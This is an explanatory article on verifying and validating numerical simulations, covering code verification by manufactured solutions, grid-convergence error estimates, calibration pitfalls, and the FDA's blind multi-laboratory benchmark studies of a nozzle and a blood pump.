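# Verification, validation and the credibility of numerical simulation models

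## What it means to verify and to validate a simulation

A numerical simulation is a computer program that approximately solves equations to work out how a real system behaves, such as air flowing over a wing or a pollutant moving through groundwater. Engineers and scientists verify and validate a simulation before they rely on its output. Verification checks the program against the equations it should solve, and validation compares its output with the real system's behavior. Schwer (2005), in *Verification and validation in computational solid mechanics and the ASME Standards Committee*, quotes the engineer Patrick Roache, who describes verification as "solving the equations right" and validation as "solving the right equations".

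People rely most on simulations when they can't run the real test. *Verification, Validation, and Predictive Capability in Computational Engineering and Physics* (Oberkampf, Trucano and Hirsch, 2003), a report for the US weapons laboratory Sandia, gives as examples the failure of a full-scale nuclear containment building, a fire spreading through a high-rise, and a nuclear weapon in a transport accident. Nobody will burn down a high-rise to check a fire model, so its users need some other reason to trust it.

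### From the cup to the number

Suppose a cup of coffee at 90 °C sits in a room at 20 °C, and someone wants to know its temperature after ten minutes. Getting from the physical cup to a computed temperature takes several steps.

The analyst first decides what to include. NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024) calls the result a conceptual model, meaning the abstractions and assumptions that represent the real system. Here the model is a liquid at a single uniform temperature, in a room that stays at 20 °C, losing heat in proportion to how much hotter it is than the room. The analyst leaves out evaporation and the cup itself. If either matters, the answer will be wrong however good the rest of the work is.

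Next come the equations, or mathematical model. With a cooling rate of 0.1 per minute they are

dT/dt = −0.1 × (T − 20), with T = 90 at the start.

The inputs can introduce an error here, for instance if the analyst took the rate of 0.1 from a different cup. Unlike most equations worth simulating, this one is simple enough to have an exact solution, T = 20 + 70e^(−0.1t), which gives 45.75 °C at ten minutes.

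A computer therefore works with a discretized version, one that moves in finite steps. The simplest recipe, Euler's method, takes the present rate of cooling and applies it for the whole of the next step, of length Δt:

T(next) = T(now) − 0.1 × (T(now) − 20) × Δt.

With steps of one minute, the coffee loses 7 degrees in the first minute and 6.3 in the second, and after ten minutes it is at 44.41 °C. That is too cold, because real cooling slows down within each minute while the recipe holds its rate constant. Steps of half a minute give 45.09 °C. The difference between the exact solution of the equations and the finite-step solution is called the *discretization error*. Here it is 1.34 degrees for the long step and 0.66 for the short one. The error shrinks in proportion to a power of the step size. That power is called the order of accuracy, and programmers can use it as a strict test of their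 code.

Mistakes can also be made by the person who writes the program or the person who runs it, who is often someone else. Suppose the programmer types a plus where the minus should be. The coffee now heats up, reaching 201.56 °C after ten minutes. Half-minute steps give 205.73 °C, and ever smaller steps approach 210.28 °C. Refining the steps still reduces the discretization error, but the answer converges to a wrong value. The mistake is obvious when coffee reaches 200 °C, but the same slip in one small term of a flow solver could shift the result by a few percent and leave it looking plausible.

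The missing evaporation is harder to spot, since no run of the program, however fine, can reveal it without a measurement to compare against. Suppose a thermometer reads 44.4 °C. (The figure is invented, but evaporation does make an open cup cool faster.) The crude one-minute run matches the measurement almost perfectly. The half-minute run does worse and the exact solution worst of all. An analyst who had made only the crude run would report a success, even though a numerical error had offset an error in the physics. Oberkampf and colleagues warn that several errors can cancel and "give the appearance of a validated solution", so they make verification the first step of validation.

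### The terms

The current vocabulary comes from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), which issued a standard set of definitions in December 2022, *Verification, Validation, and Uncertainty Quantification Terminology in Computational Modeling and Simulation*. ASME explains the concepts in its teaching slides, *Introduction to VVUQ* (2025).

According to the slides, *verification* establishes that a computed result is mathematically correct and numerically accurate. It has two parts. In *code verification*, a tester runs the program on a problem with a known solution to find mistakes in the algorithm or the programming. Such a test would quickly expose the plus sign error. In *solution verification*, the analyst estimates the numerical error in a particular output for an application with no known exact solution. Part of that error comes from rounding, part from stopping an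 iterative calculation early and, in models that use random draws, part from drawing too few samples. Discretization error is often the largest part and is difficult to estimate in practice, according to Roy's encyclopedia entry *Verification*.

We can estimate the error without the exact answer by comparing the two coffee runs. Their results differ by about 0.7 degrees. If halving the step halves the error, the finer run must still be off by about 0.7 degrees. Its actual error is 0.66 degrees.

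Developers and users usually divide the work along the same line. NAFEMS's *What is Verification and Validation?*, a leaflet from an association for engineering simulation, assigns code verification mainly to the software's developers and the check on the individual calculation mainly to its user, because a developer cannot check a grid that somebody else will build. According to the leaflet, users in solid mechanics too often skip the grid-refinement study, though it is fairly easy to do. Even with diligent testing, as Oberkampf and colleagues point out, nobody can prove a complex code free of errors, so the test results apply only to the cases tested.

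*Validation* is the assessment of a model's accuracy against measurements of the real system. Most definitions add "from the perspective of the intended uses of the model", and engineers disagree about whether that phrase includes deciding if the model is accurate enough for those uses. Oberkampf and colleagues read validation narrowly, as measuring the gap between simulation and experiment, and leave that decision to others. They report that the US Department of Defense community treats the decision as part of validation. Eça, Dowding and Roache (2022), in *On the Interpretation and Scope of the V&V 20 Standard*, also take the narrow reading of ASME's standard for fluid dynamics and heat transfer, in which the procedure estimates the model's error whether or not that error meets a requirement. A reader who meets the phrase "a validated model" should therefore check which meaning is intended,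 because in the narrow sense the error may have been measured and found to be large.

*Calibration*, also called tuning, is the adjustment of a model's parameters to improve its agreement with known data.

*Uncertainty quantification* means finding out how uncertain a result is and where the uncertainty comes from. ASME describes three steps: characterize the uncertain quantities, run the model across their plausible values, and interpret the spread in the output that matters, the *quantity of interest*. If the coffee's cooling rate is known only to within 10%, the exact solution at ten minutes lies between 43.3 and 48.5 °C. That range is much larger than the discretization error, so an analyst's time is better spent measuring the rate than reducing that error.

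ASME's *Introduction to VVUQ* (2026) combines these ideas in a worked example that again uses Euler's method, this time to simulate a small ball launched at 50 metres per second. The model includes gravity and air drag but ignores wind and spin. Ten test launches averaged 80.26 m. Ten thousand simulation runs, with air density, drag, launch speed and launch angle drawn at random from their plausible ranges, averaged 86.61 m with a standard deviation of 5.89 m, and the time step contributed a numerical error of about 2.78 m. ASME attributes the 6.35 m overshoot to model-form error, the kind that ignoring wind or spin would cause. That seems premature, since the gap is smaller than the combined numerical and input uncertainty of 6.52 m. ASME itself proposes determining the drag coefficient more precisely and shortening the time step before reassessing the gap.

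Other fields use these words differently. ASME warns that systems engineers mean something else by both. Hydrologists have used "verification" for a second round of data fitting, in which they take a groundwater model fitted to one period of field records and try it on another. By the definitions above, this is validation if they leave the parameters unchanged and further calibration if they adjust them. These conflicting meanings contributed to later disputes, including the one over whether anyone can validate a model of a natural system.

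### Why a fitted match is weak evidence

The thermometer in the earlier example read 44.4 °C. An analyst with a correct program and a very fine time step gets 45.75 °C. To match the reading, the analyst raises the cooling rate, which was a rough figure, from 0.1 to 0.1054, and the model now gives 44.4 °C.

This agreement shows almost nothing, because nearly any formula with one adjustable number can be made to fit one measurement. A much worse model, in which coffee cools by a constant number of degrees per minute, also gives 44.4 °C at ten minutes if that number is set to 4.56. At twenty minutes it gives −1.2 °C, even though the room is at 20 °C.

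The fit also hides the fact that evaporation caused the extra cooling, because the new rate now includes its effect. If a lid stops the evaporation, the tuned model will be wrong where the untuned one was right. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) cites a statistical framework by Kennedy and O'Hagan that guards against this by separating uncertainty about the parameters from *model discrepancy*, the systematic error that would remain even at the best parameter values. With a single reading, though, no statistical method could tell a wrong rate from missing evaporation. The analyst would need readings from other conditions, such as a lidded cup.

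The usual rule is that validation needs data that were not used in the calibration. *From FAIR to CURE* (2025), a set of guidelines for biological models, describes a convincing validation as one in which the parameters are fitted to one set of measurements and the model then reproduces a second set that was not used in the fitting. NAFEMS goes further and advises experimenters to keep their results from the modellers until the simulation is finished. People who have seen the results tend to tune the model towards them, and the comparison then shows how well the model can be made to match a known result.

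Calibration is still a legitimate practice. Structural engineers often cannot work out from first principles how a joint between two parts deforms, and Oberkampf and colleagues credit them with good results from estimating such properties from vibration tests, though they object to calling this "model validation". A calibrated match can also provide some evidence for a model. Had the analyst fitted the single cooling rate to twenty readings spread over an hour, the fit would also have tested the shape of the curve, and the straight-line model would have failed badly. *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (Pathmanathan, 2024), a presentation of guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), lists calibration as evidence that a manufacturer may submit, in a category separate from validation results. The strength of that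 evidence depends on how many free parameters the modeller could adjust and how many independent facts the model had to match.

### Credibility belongs to a use

Even a clean comparison with fresh data tests a model only under particular conditions. Oberkampf and colleagues say that validation results should be read as "historical statements" about how accurate the model was on the problems tested, so anything about a new case is an inference. ASME calls the range of tested conditions the *validation domain* and compares it with the range in which people intend to use the model. The analyst is interpolating if the intended use lies inside the validation domain and extrapolating if it lies outside. For example, a coffee model checked in still indoor air may do poorly on a windy terrace. Oberkampf and colleagues had no general method for measuring how far a new case is from the tested ones,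 and they expected the problem to remain a research topic.

Whether a model is valid depends on the accuracy the user needs as well as on the conditions. In the ball example, ASME supposes that the user needs the range to within 7 m. The overall error bound, which includes the measured overshoot and all the uncertainties, is about 13 m, so the model fails. A user who needed the range only to within 15 m might accept the same program and the same runs.

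Regulators have made this a formal procedure. The FDA guidance starts with a question about the real world, such as whether an implant will resist fatigue fracture under the worst expected load. The manufacturer then states the *context of use*, which covers what the model will compute and what other evidence, such as physical fatigue tests, will help answer the question. Next, the manufacturer assesses the risk that a wrong simulation leads to a harmful decision. *Validation of a Computational Respiratory System Model for Mechanical Ventilation* (2026) summarizes ASME's standard for medical devices, under which that risk depends on how much the decision relies on the model and how bad a wrong decision would be. The higher the risk, the more checking the model should get. Schwer compares this to the different standards of proof in civil and criminal courts. He writes that a bad prediction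 about a Mars lander wastes money, while a bad prediction about a high-rise in an earthquake can kill people.

### Where the engineering practice came from

The Society for Computer Simulation drew the basic diagram in 1979, showing reality, a conceptual model and a computerized model, with the checks that connect them. The Department of Defense published definitions in 1994, but they left unclear whether verification covered the accuracy of the numerical solution, a serious gap for anyone who solves the equations of fluid flow on a grid. A committee of the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics (AIAA) added a phrase to cover it, and in 1998 published a guide for fluid dynamics that Oberkampf and colleagues call the first engineering standards document to address the concerns of computational physics.

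Validation requires people who run simulations and people who run experiments to work together, and fluid dynamics needed that cooperation. By one account, the two groups in the United States had often behaved as rivals, with simulation drawing attention and funding in a domain that had belonged to experiment. Meanwhile, the Department of Energy, whose laboratories include Sandia, had taken a strong interest in the subject through its own simulation programme.

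The AIAA committee wanted a matching guide for solid mechanics and looked for another professional society to write it. According to Schwer, who took part, four people recruited a committee in 1999 and made a special effort to find experimenters and specialists in uncertainty. ASME approved it as a standards committee in September 2001. Its guide for solid mechanics followed in 2006, and ASME later added standards for fluid dynamics and heat transfer (2009) and for medical devices (2018). A terminology standard followed in 2022 because, according to the trade magazine Machine Design, industries still used the terms inconsistently. ASME has scheduled the next edition for 2027.

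## Checking a flow solver against invented exact solutions

Code verification needs a problem with a known exact solution, but the equations of fluid flow have few exact solutions, and those tend to be too simple to test much. In Couette flow, where fluid lies between two parallel plates and one plate slides, the exact velocity rises in a straight line from one plate to the other. The viscous diffusion term depends on the curvature of that profile, so it is zero everywhere. A programmer could code the term incorrectly and the program would still match the exact solution. Roache (2019), in *The Method of Manufactured Solutions for Code Verification*, complains that some early accuracy claims for commercial flow programs rested on problems like this one.

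Roache and Steinberg published a way around the difficulty in 1984. The tester chooses a solution first, then alters the problem to fit it. Engineers now call this the method of manufactured solutions. In 2000, Salari and Knupp at Sandia tried it on a flow program in which one of them had planted mistakes.

### Choosing the answer first

Roy (2004) sets out the method in six steps in *Review of Code and Solution Verification Procedures for Computational Simulation*. The steps are easy to follow when applied to the heat equation, which describes how temperature evens out along a rod.

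1. Choose the equations. Here there is only one, ∂T/∂t − α ∂²T/∂x² = 0, where α measures how quickly heat spreads through the material.
2. Choose a solution, such as T = e^(−t) sin x.
3. Substitute it into the equation. Both ∂T/∂t and ∂²T/∂x² come to −e^(−t) sin x, so the left-hand side is (α − 1) e^(−t) sin x instead of zero. The chosen T therefore solves a slightly different equation exactly: ∂T/∂t − α ∂²T/∂x² = (α − 1) e^(−t) sin x.
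4. Add the new right-hand side, called the source term, to the program and run it on several grids. The starting temperatures and the temperatures at the ends of the rod come from the chosen formula.
5. Subtract the chosen solution from the program's output. What remains is the discretization error.
6. Check whether the error shrinks at the rate that theory predicts as the grid gets finer.

The source term acts like a heater along the rod, with its output set at every point so that the temperature follows the formula. The heater doesn't have to be physically possible, since the test concerns only the mathematics.

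The tester never gives the program the answer for the inside of the rod after the start. The program has to calculate it, using the same code for diffusion and time-stepping that it would use on a real problem. The procedure is therefore not circular, though it sounds that way, and Roache writes that even senior researchers misunderstood it at first.

For the sixth step, the tester needs a predicted rate. A simple program for the heat equation replaces ∂T/∂t with the change in T over one time step divided by Δt, and ∂²T/∂x² with (T(left) − 2T(here) + T(right))/Δx². Roy expands these expressions as Taylor series and finds that the largest leftover terms are proportional to Δt and Δx². The scheme is therefore first-order in time and second-order in space, which is its *formal* order of accuracy. Halving Δx should cut the spatial part of the error to a quarter.

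The *observed* order comes from the program's output. On a fine enough grid of spacing h, the error is roughly C × h^p, where C is a constant and p is the order. If the coarse spacing is r times the fine one, dividing the two errors removes C and leaves r^p, so

p = ln(coarse error / fine error) / ln r.

The two runs of the coffee model had errors of 1.344 and 0.658 degrees, with r = 2. That gives p ≈ 1.03, close to the 1 expected of Euler's method, which is first-order. With a quarter-minute step, p falls to about 1.02. It approaches 1 without reaching it because the formula ignores smaller terms in the error.

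### Why a good-looking answer is not enough

Suppose that α is 2, that the rod runs from x = 0 to x = π, and that the tester compares temperatures at its midpoint after one unit of time. The exact value is 0.3679. Now suppose a second copy of the program contains a mistake: someone typed 2.02 for α in the diffusion term. With time steps small enough to ignore, the two programs have these errors:

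| Grid spacing | Size of error, correct program | Size of error, faulty program |
|---|---|---|
| π/8 | 0.00601 | 0.00136 |
| π/16 | 0.00150 | 0.00313 |
| π/32 | 0.00037 | 0.00424 |

On the coarsest grid the faulty program is more accurate than the correct one, because the typing mistake happens to offset most of the discretization error. All three of the faulty program's answers are within 1.2% of the exact value, and an engineer looking at a plot of them would see nothing wrong. Refining the grid exposes the mistake, because the correct program's error falls by a factor of four with each refinement (an observed order of 2.0), while the faulty program's error grows towards a limit of about 0.0046.

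Roy ranks tests of a program by how hard they are to pass. In the weakest, an expert judges whether the output seems right. In the second, the tester measures the error and checks whether it is small. In the third, the tester checks whether the error shrinks as the grid gets finer, and in the strictest, whether it shrinks at the formal rate. The faulty program above fails the third test, but programs with many other mistakes would pass it. If a slip turns a second-order scheme into a first-order one, the error still goes to zero, only more slowly, and the tester has to measure the rate to notice.

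This test can be surprisingly sensitive. Roache describes analysts who at first doubt that it can detect subtle errors and later object that it detects too many. In some problems, using a cruder formula at a single boundary point barely changes the size of the error but reduces the whole solution to first-order accuracy.

The invented solution must be smooth, and it must not make any term of the equations vanish. In two dimensions, for example, the sum of a function of x and a function of y makes ∂²u/∂x∂y zero everywhere, so it can't test a term containing that derivative. The terms should also be of similar size, or a large one will hide a mistake in a small one. Roy, Nelson and colleagues (2004), in *Verification of Euler / Navier-Stokes Codes using the Method of Manufactured Solutions*, therefore gave their imaginary gas a viscosity of 10 N·s/m², roughly half a million times that of air.

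Researchers disagree about whether invented solutions need to be physically realistic. Eça and colleagues used ones that resembled real turbulent flow near a wall. Veluri, Roy and Luke (2012) report in *Comprehensive Code Verification Techniques for Finite Volume CFD Codes* that these solutions often made the calculation unstable or slowed its convergence. They used sines and cosines instead, arguing that a mathematical test gains nothing from resembling a real flow. That seems right for finding programming mistakes. A realistic solution might still serve a different purpose, revealing that a scheme performs poorly under the conditions its users care about.

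### The planted mistakes

Salari and Knupp's report, *Code Verification by the Method of Manufactured Solutions* (2000), claims that the procedure can identify any coding mistake that affects a method's order of accuracy. This is nearly true by definition, because if a mistake changes the order and the test exercises the faulty line on fine enough grids, the observed order will be wrong. Researchers still needed to check whether someone running the test on a large program would notice.

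Roache describes an experiment in which Knupp altered a flow code that Salari had written and already verified. The code solved the full time-dependent Navier–Stokes equations, which govern viscous flow, for both compressible and incompressible fluids, and it had many options. Knupp did not tell Salari what he had changed, and Salari tested each altered version with manufactured solutions.

Salari and Knupp went through 21 cases. One was a placebo, in which Knupp had changed nothing. Several involved something other than the solution itself, such as a wrong time step or a mistake in processing the results after the run. Ten contained errors that would make the program's answers less accurate, and Salari detected all ten, along with several less serious mistakes.

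He missed several of what Roache calls formal mistakes, which do not alter the order of convergence. This was expected, because the test measures only how the error in the answer changes with the grid. Roache's example is a mistake in an iterative routine, the part of a program that repeatedly improves a guess until it settles. If the mistake only makes the routine take more rounds to settle, the final answer is the same, so comparing answers cannot reveal it. Roache regards such mistakes as a matter of efficiency and outside code verification.

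Catching all ten mistakes is a good result, but ten is a small sample. A test that caught only 74% of such mistakes would still catch all ten about one time in twenty. The experiment used one program, and the tester had written it, so he or she knew it better than most testers would. A colleague planted the mistakes, which may differ from the ones programmers make by accident. A single placebo gives little information about how often the method raises a false alarm.

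### Mistakes that nobody planted

Accidental mistakes in working programs provide better evidence on that point. Roy and colleagues tested the flow solvers Premo, which Sandia was developing for the US nuclear weapons programme, and Wind, which the Air Force's Arnold center, NASA and Boeing maintain. They ran frictionless supersonic flow and viscous subsonic flow on grids ranging from 9 × 9 to 129 × 129 points. In both programs, the drop in error with each refinement approached the expected factor of four.

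Before that, the method had exposed two coding mistakes. In one, setting a limiter to zero also removed the gradient term that makes the scheme second-order, so the program behaved as first-order. In the other, the program had turned on terms for a rotating frame of reference that no one had requested, and these produced an error with no consistent order of convergence.

Pautz, in *Verification of Transport Codes by the Method of Manufactured Solutions*, applied the method to Attila, a Los Alamos program that calculates how radiation travels through matter. He began with solutions so simple that Attila should have reproduced them exactly, apart from rounding, but it did not. He traced the failures to mistakes in the routines that read the input and in the handling of certain boundary data. He also found that the program divided by zero when two scattering coefficients were equal.

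After fixing these, Pautz found that not everything Attila computed was third-order accurate in space, as he had believed. The tests showed third order only for averages over the whole problem and second order for the values in individual cells. The program was correct, and his expectation was wrong because the earlier analysis had considered only one spatial dimension. For a while his test results were also misleading, because his first way of feeding the source term into the program introduced an error large enough to change the observed order.

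A wrong order therefore needs investigating, but the program may not be at fault. The possible causes Roy lists include a coding mistake, a defective algorithm, a solution that is not smooth enough, and grids too coarse for the leading error term to dominate. Errors from rounding and unfinished iteration can also spoil the calculation of p, so he advises keeping each at least 100 times smaller than the discretization error. *A Manufactured Solution for Verifying CFD Boundary Conditions Part II* (2005) reports two cases with a lower order than expected. The testers traced one to a coding mistake but had found no cause for the other, a test of a wall along which fluid slips freely.

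### What a pass leaves open

The coding mistake in that 2005 study was in a correction to the calculated gradients, and it would have been undetectable on a Cartesian mesh, a grid of regular rectangular cells. The testers found it because they used skewed and uneven cells. Roy and colleagues had used only uniform Cartesian meshes for Premo and Wind, so their test could not have caught a mistake like this. They acknowledge this limitation, and also include changes over time and variable viscosity in their list of what they had not verified.

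A pass thus covers only the options that the test exercised. Veluri and colleagues covered more options in another flow program by using meshes with mixed cell shapes, curved boundaries, and skewed and stretched cells. This took extra work because the formula for p requires the mesh to be refined by the same factor everywhere. They knew of no commercial software that could do this for irregular three-dimensional meshes, so they wrote their own, which started from a regular grid and cut each cube into five tetrahedra. Even a test that covers every option can miss a limit hidden in the code. In an earlier paper, Roache mentions that a line of code might restrict some parameter to a certain range, which a test would not reveal unless it reached the edge of that range.

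A smooth invented solution leaves a solver's shock-handling code largely untested. Pressure jumps almost instantly in a shock, and there even a nominally second-order scheme usually drops to first order. Some testers check the shock-handling code separately on simple shocks with known solutions, and since about 2014 others have used invented solutions that include jumps.

Some errors also remain however much the grid is refined. A simulation of a wing covers a limited region, and placing the outer boundary too close to the wing distorts the flow on every grid. Users can detect this only by moving the boundary and running the program again. Checking against invented solutions also does not show whether a program is fast or stable, or whether its equations describe anything real.

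One practical objection to the method is the work involved. Roache quotes a reviewer, Rider, who says that it places a large burden on development teams and that the source terms are difficult and error-prone. For a real flow solver, these terms run to many lines of algebra, which testers usually have software derive and convert into code. This can introduce errors too. In one study, the software wrote the constants with too few digits, which spoiled the first round of tests. Roache accepts that there is a burden but thinks the traditional approach takes more work. If a program has 100 combinations of options and each needs ten simplified problems to cover all the terms, the traditional approach requires 1,000 grid studies, while one sufficiently general manufactured solution would need only 100.

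Engineers also disagree about whether code verification ever ends. Roache compares it to proving a theorem. Once a program has passed a test on a solution that exercises every term, he argues, further tests on easier problems add almost nothing. Others see verification as a gradual accumulation of evidence. Roy and colleagues agree with Roache, provided nobody changes the code afterwards. Since developers change a working program all the time, both views lead to much the same routine of repeating the tests after each change. But Roache cites a 2015 assessment by Roy, which concluded that users should generally not assume a commercial, open-source or government program has been verified.

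### Estimating the error when nobody knows the answer

For a real wing there is no exact solution to compare with the computed one, so the analyst has to estimate the error by comparing runs, as in the coffee example. Roy focuses on methods based on Richardson extrapolation because they work with any numerical scheme.

The derivation starts from the same formula as before. If the fine-grid result differs from the exact one by C × h^p, the coarse-grid result differs from it by C × (rh)^p. Subtracting one from the other removes the unknown exact value, and rearranging gives

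exact ≈ fine + (fine − coarse) / (r^p − 1).

In an invented example, a second-order solver computes the drag coefficient of a wing on three grids, each with half the spacing of the last, and gets 0.0296, 0.0284 and 0.0281. The successive changes are 0.0012 and 0.0003. With three grids the analyst can calculate the observed order from the ratio of these changes, p = ln(0.0012/0.0003) / ln 2 = 2, which agrees with the formal order. The extrapolated drag coefficient is then 0.0281 − 0.0003/3 = 0.0280.

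The estimate is only as good as the assumption that a single term dominates the error, so analysts usually report a margin around the fine-grid result instead of relying on the extrapolated value. Roache's *grid convergence index* is a common way of calculating it:

GCI = F × |(fine − coarse) / fine| / (r^p − 1).

F is a safety factor, normally 1.25 when three or more grids have confirmed the order and 3 when the analyst has only two grids and must assume the order. In the example the index is 1.25 × 0.0107 / 3, or about 0.44%, so the analyst would report a drag coefficient of 0.0281 with a numerical uncertainty of about 0.0001. The safety factor is a rule of thumb, and the estimated uncertainty can be too small if all the grids are too coarse.

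Richardson extrapolation cannot detect a programming mistake. For the coffee program that contains the wrong sign, it gives about 210 °C, close to the wrong temperature that the program converges to. Roache therefore insists that code verification come before any estimate of the error in a particular run.

### Trained neural networks

Some simulations now replace part or all of a conventional solver with a neural network. One approach trains the network on a solver's past results so it can produce similar ones quickly. Another trains it to satisfy the equations directly, by penalizing it wherever its output violates them.

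The strictest of Roy's tests is hard to apply to either. With a conventional solver, the tester can halve the grid spacing and check whether the error changes as theory predicts. A network's error depends on its size, its training examples and how well the training went, and theory rarely supplies a rate that practical training achieves. If a larger network does no better than a smaller one, the cause could equally be a bug, too little data or a training run that got stuck.

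Manufactured solutions can still be used to measure the error itself. If a network is trained on the equations, the tester can add the source term to the penalty and compare the output with the chosen formula. A network trained on past results may have no way to accept a source term, and an invented solution will probably look unlike anything in its training data, so a large error would be weak evidence about its accuracy on the cases it was built for. The tester can instead compare such a network with a verified conventional solver on new cases of the intended kind. This measures accuracy on those cases but provides no rule for predicting the error on the next one, like the rule for grid refinement.

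## Blind predictions of a blood pump and a nozzle

A flow solver that has passed code verification can still predict the wrong flow through a real device. Manufacturers use these solvers to design catheters, artificial heart valves and blood pumps, and some send the results to the FDA as evidence that a product is safe. To find out how much it could rely on such evidence, the agency designed two simple devices, a nozzle and a blood pump. Laboratories measured the flow through each, and the FDA invited groups around the world to predict the measurements without seeing them.

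A blind study keeps modellers from tuning their simulations towards a known result. When many groups predict the behaviour of the same device from the same information, the study also shows how much the answer depends on who runs the simulation. Readers can't learn this from one group's published success, and they rarely hear about its unpublished attempts.

### The nozzle

The nozzle is a pipe 12 mm wide that narrows through a cone to a 4 mm throat and then abruptly widens to 12 mm again. Syringes, catheters and dialysis tubing have similar features. Fluid leaves the throat as a fast jet that spreads until it fills the pipe. Upstream of that point, slow eddies form between the jet and the wall.

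Whether a flow is smooth (laminar) or turbulent depends largely on its Reynolds number, the ratio of inertial to viscous forces in the fluid. The FDA chose five flow rates, with Reynolds numbers in the throat of 500 (laminar), 2,000 (transitional between laminar and turbulent), and 3,500, 5,000 and 6,500 (turbulent). Twenty-eight groups submitted simulations.

Meanwhile, three laboratories built the nozzle in clear acrylic and pumped through it a fluid that bends light as much as acrylic does, so they could see inside without distortion. They added tiny glass beads to the fluid, lit a thin slice of the flow with a laser and took pairs of photographs in quick succession. Software then calculated the fluid's speed from how far the beads had moved between photographs. Hariharan, Giarra and colleagues report in *Multilaboratory Particle Image Velocimetry Analysis of the FDA Benchmark Nozzle Model*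 that the speeds measured by the laboratories agreed to within about 10% in most places in the laminar and turbulent cases.

The simulations agreed much less well, even in the laminar case, which should have been the easiest. Beyond the sudden widening, the standard deviation of the 28 predictions was more than 60% of their mean, and only four fell within the confidence intervals of the measurements.

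One common source of error was using a turbulence model where the flow was laminar. A turbulence model is a set of extra equations that represents the mixing caused by eddies too small for the grid. Turbulent mixing evens out the speed across a pipe. In the measurements, the fluid at the centre of the throat moved at about 1.8 times the average speed when the flow was laminar and only about 1.3 times when it was turbulent, so groups that made this error predicted a central speed that was too low. Their programs may have had no mistakes, since the user decides whether to turn the turbulence model on. In the transitional case and the slowest turbulent one, groups also had particular trouble with the region beyond the widening, where the flow separates from the wall.

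Eleven groups also predicted damage to blood, but nobody could check their predictions. The nozzle hardly damaged blood at the flow rates they had simulated, so the laboratories had to run the blood tests at higher rates.

### When the laboratories disagreed

In the transitional case, even the measured speeds at the centre of the jet varied by about 60% between laboratories at 60 mm past the widening. In one laboratory the jet stayed smooth and reached the wall about 80 mm downstream, while in the other two it broke up into turbulence and reached the wall at about 60 mm.

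Hariharan and colleagues tested two possible causes. Small errors in measuring viscosity and flow rate made each laboratory's Reynolds number uncertain by about 10%. When the first laboratory raised its Reynolds number by 10%, its jet broke up early too. A 10% change could alter the central speed by about 55%, but altered it by less than 3% in the laminar case.

The other possible cause was a mixing tank upstream of the nozzle. The first laboratory's tank was about four times as large as those in the other two laboratories, which may have steadied the incoming flow. Speeds in the throat fluctuated about 12 times as much in the other two laboratories. When the first laboratory switched to a small tank, its jet broke up as theirs had, and the disagreement fell to about 15%.

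The laboratories' measurements therefore differed because the flows themselves differed, not because of the cameras. The flow depended on a detail that nobody had specified for either the laboratories or the modellers. A simulation with a smooth jet would have matched the measurements from one laboratory and disagreed with those from the other two. If only one laboratory had taken measurements, nobody would have noticed the problem.

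To test the effect of careless work, the first laboratory also broke several of its own rules at once, for example by shortening the inlet pipe, letting the temperature drift and taking too few photographs. The central speed was then about 20% off, and the peak turbulent stress about 70% off. This stress matters because it can tear blood cells apart. Laboratories calculate it from the measured velocities, which amplifies small errors. When all three laboratories analysed the same 100 pairs of photographs with their own software, their peak speeds differed by less than 1% but their peak turbulent stresses by about 15%.

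### The pump

The second study used the FDA's blood pump, which is closer to a real medical device. Its four-bladed rotor, 52 mm across, drives blood outwards and through a narrow throat into a widening outlet, the diffuser. *Results of the Interlaboratory Computational Fluid Dynamics Study* (Ponnaluri, Hariharan and colleagues, 2022) describes 23 participants' attempts to predict the pump's behavior. One participant simulated the pump in two ways, which made 24 submissions.

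The organisers supplied the pump's geometry, the fluid's properties and the measured flow at the inlet, and participants chose everything else. They had to cover six operating conditions, with flow rates from 2.5 to 7 litres a minute and rotor speeds of 2,500 or 3,500 revolutions a minute. For each condition, they had to predict the rise in pressure across the pump, the velocity of the fluid inside it, and hemolysis, the bursting of red blood cells. A laboratory measured hemolysis by running pig blood through the pump for two hours and testing how much hemoglobin the burst cells had released into the plasma.

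Ten submissions came within two standard deviations of the mean measured pressure at all six conditions, but none of them also predicted the velocity to within 20% in every region that the organisers compared. Participant 4 came closest, exceeding 20% only in the diffuser, where the error was 20.9%. Most participants made their largest velocity errors in the diffuser, partly because the jet leans towards one wall at low flow rates and towards the other at high ones.

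The grids ranged from about half a million cells to 76.5 million, yet the submissions with finer grids were not clearly more accurate. Refining a grid reduces the discretization error of a given model, but these submissions differed in much more than their grids. Accuracy also varied among submissions that used the same turbulence model. Of the 13 that used the most popular one, six predicted the pressure correctly at all six conditions.

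In 14 submissions, the participants saved computing time by holding the rotor in one position and accounting for its rotation in the equations. The others simulated the blades turning. Both approaches gave similar errors in pressure. At one condition, though, the measurements showed fast fluid reaching the pump's housing near the blades. Every simulation with turning blades reproduced this and none with a fixed rotor did, so a manufacturer that checked only the pressure would have missed the fixed-rotor simulations' error.

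The study's open design let participants vary the solver, the grid, the turbulence model and the treatment of the rotor all at once, so Ponnaluri and colleagues could not isolate the effect of any one choice. They also left out results that looked like reporting mistakes, such as a negative pressure rise. This is reasonable in a study of modelling methods, but it makes the submissions look somewhat better than they would have to a customer who received them unfiltered.

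### The right answer from the wrong flow

Only eight participants predicted hemolysis, probably because most solvers don't include it and users have to write the code for it themselves. The organisers set aside two sets of predictions that seemed to contain reporting errors and compared the other six with the measured levels. Participant 1's predictions were within one standard deviation of the measured mean at all six conditions. (This count is from the results; the abstract has "a majority of the conditions".) Only 8 of the other five participants' 30 predictions were that close, and many of the rest were off by a factor of ten or more.

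Participant 1 had also produced one of the poorer simulations of the flow. The predicted pressure was too high at every condition and never within two standard deviations of the measured mean. Here are the results for the first four participants, using the fixed-rotor version for participant 3:

| Participant | Pressure right (of 6 conditions) | Velocity within 20% | Hemolysis level right (of 6 conditions) |
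|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Inaccurate in many cases | 6 |
| 2 | 6 | 2 of 3 usable comparisons | 2 |
| 3 | 6 | 6 of 9 comparisons | 0 |
| 4 | 6 | 8 of 9 comparisons | 2 |

Seven of the eight participants calculated hemolysis from a power law, which usually has the form

damage = C × stress^a × time^b.

The modeller takes C, a and b from earlier experiments, and different published values give very different answers. Suppose, for example, that a is 2 and that a poor flow calculation overstates the stress by 30% everywhere. The predicted damage is then 1.69 times too high. If the modeller also chooses a value of C that is 41% too low, the two errors cancel, and they do so at all six conditions if the stress is 30% too high in each. Ponnaluri and colleagues suspect that participant 1 made a lucky choice of constants, though they can't confirm it.

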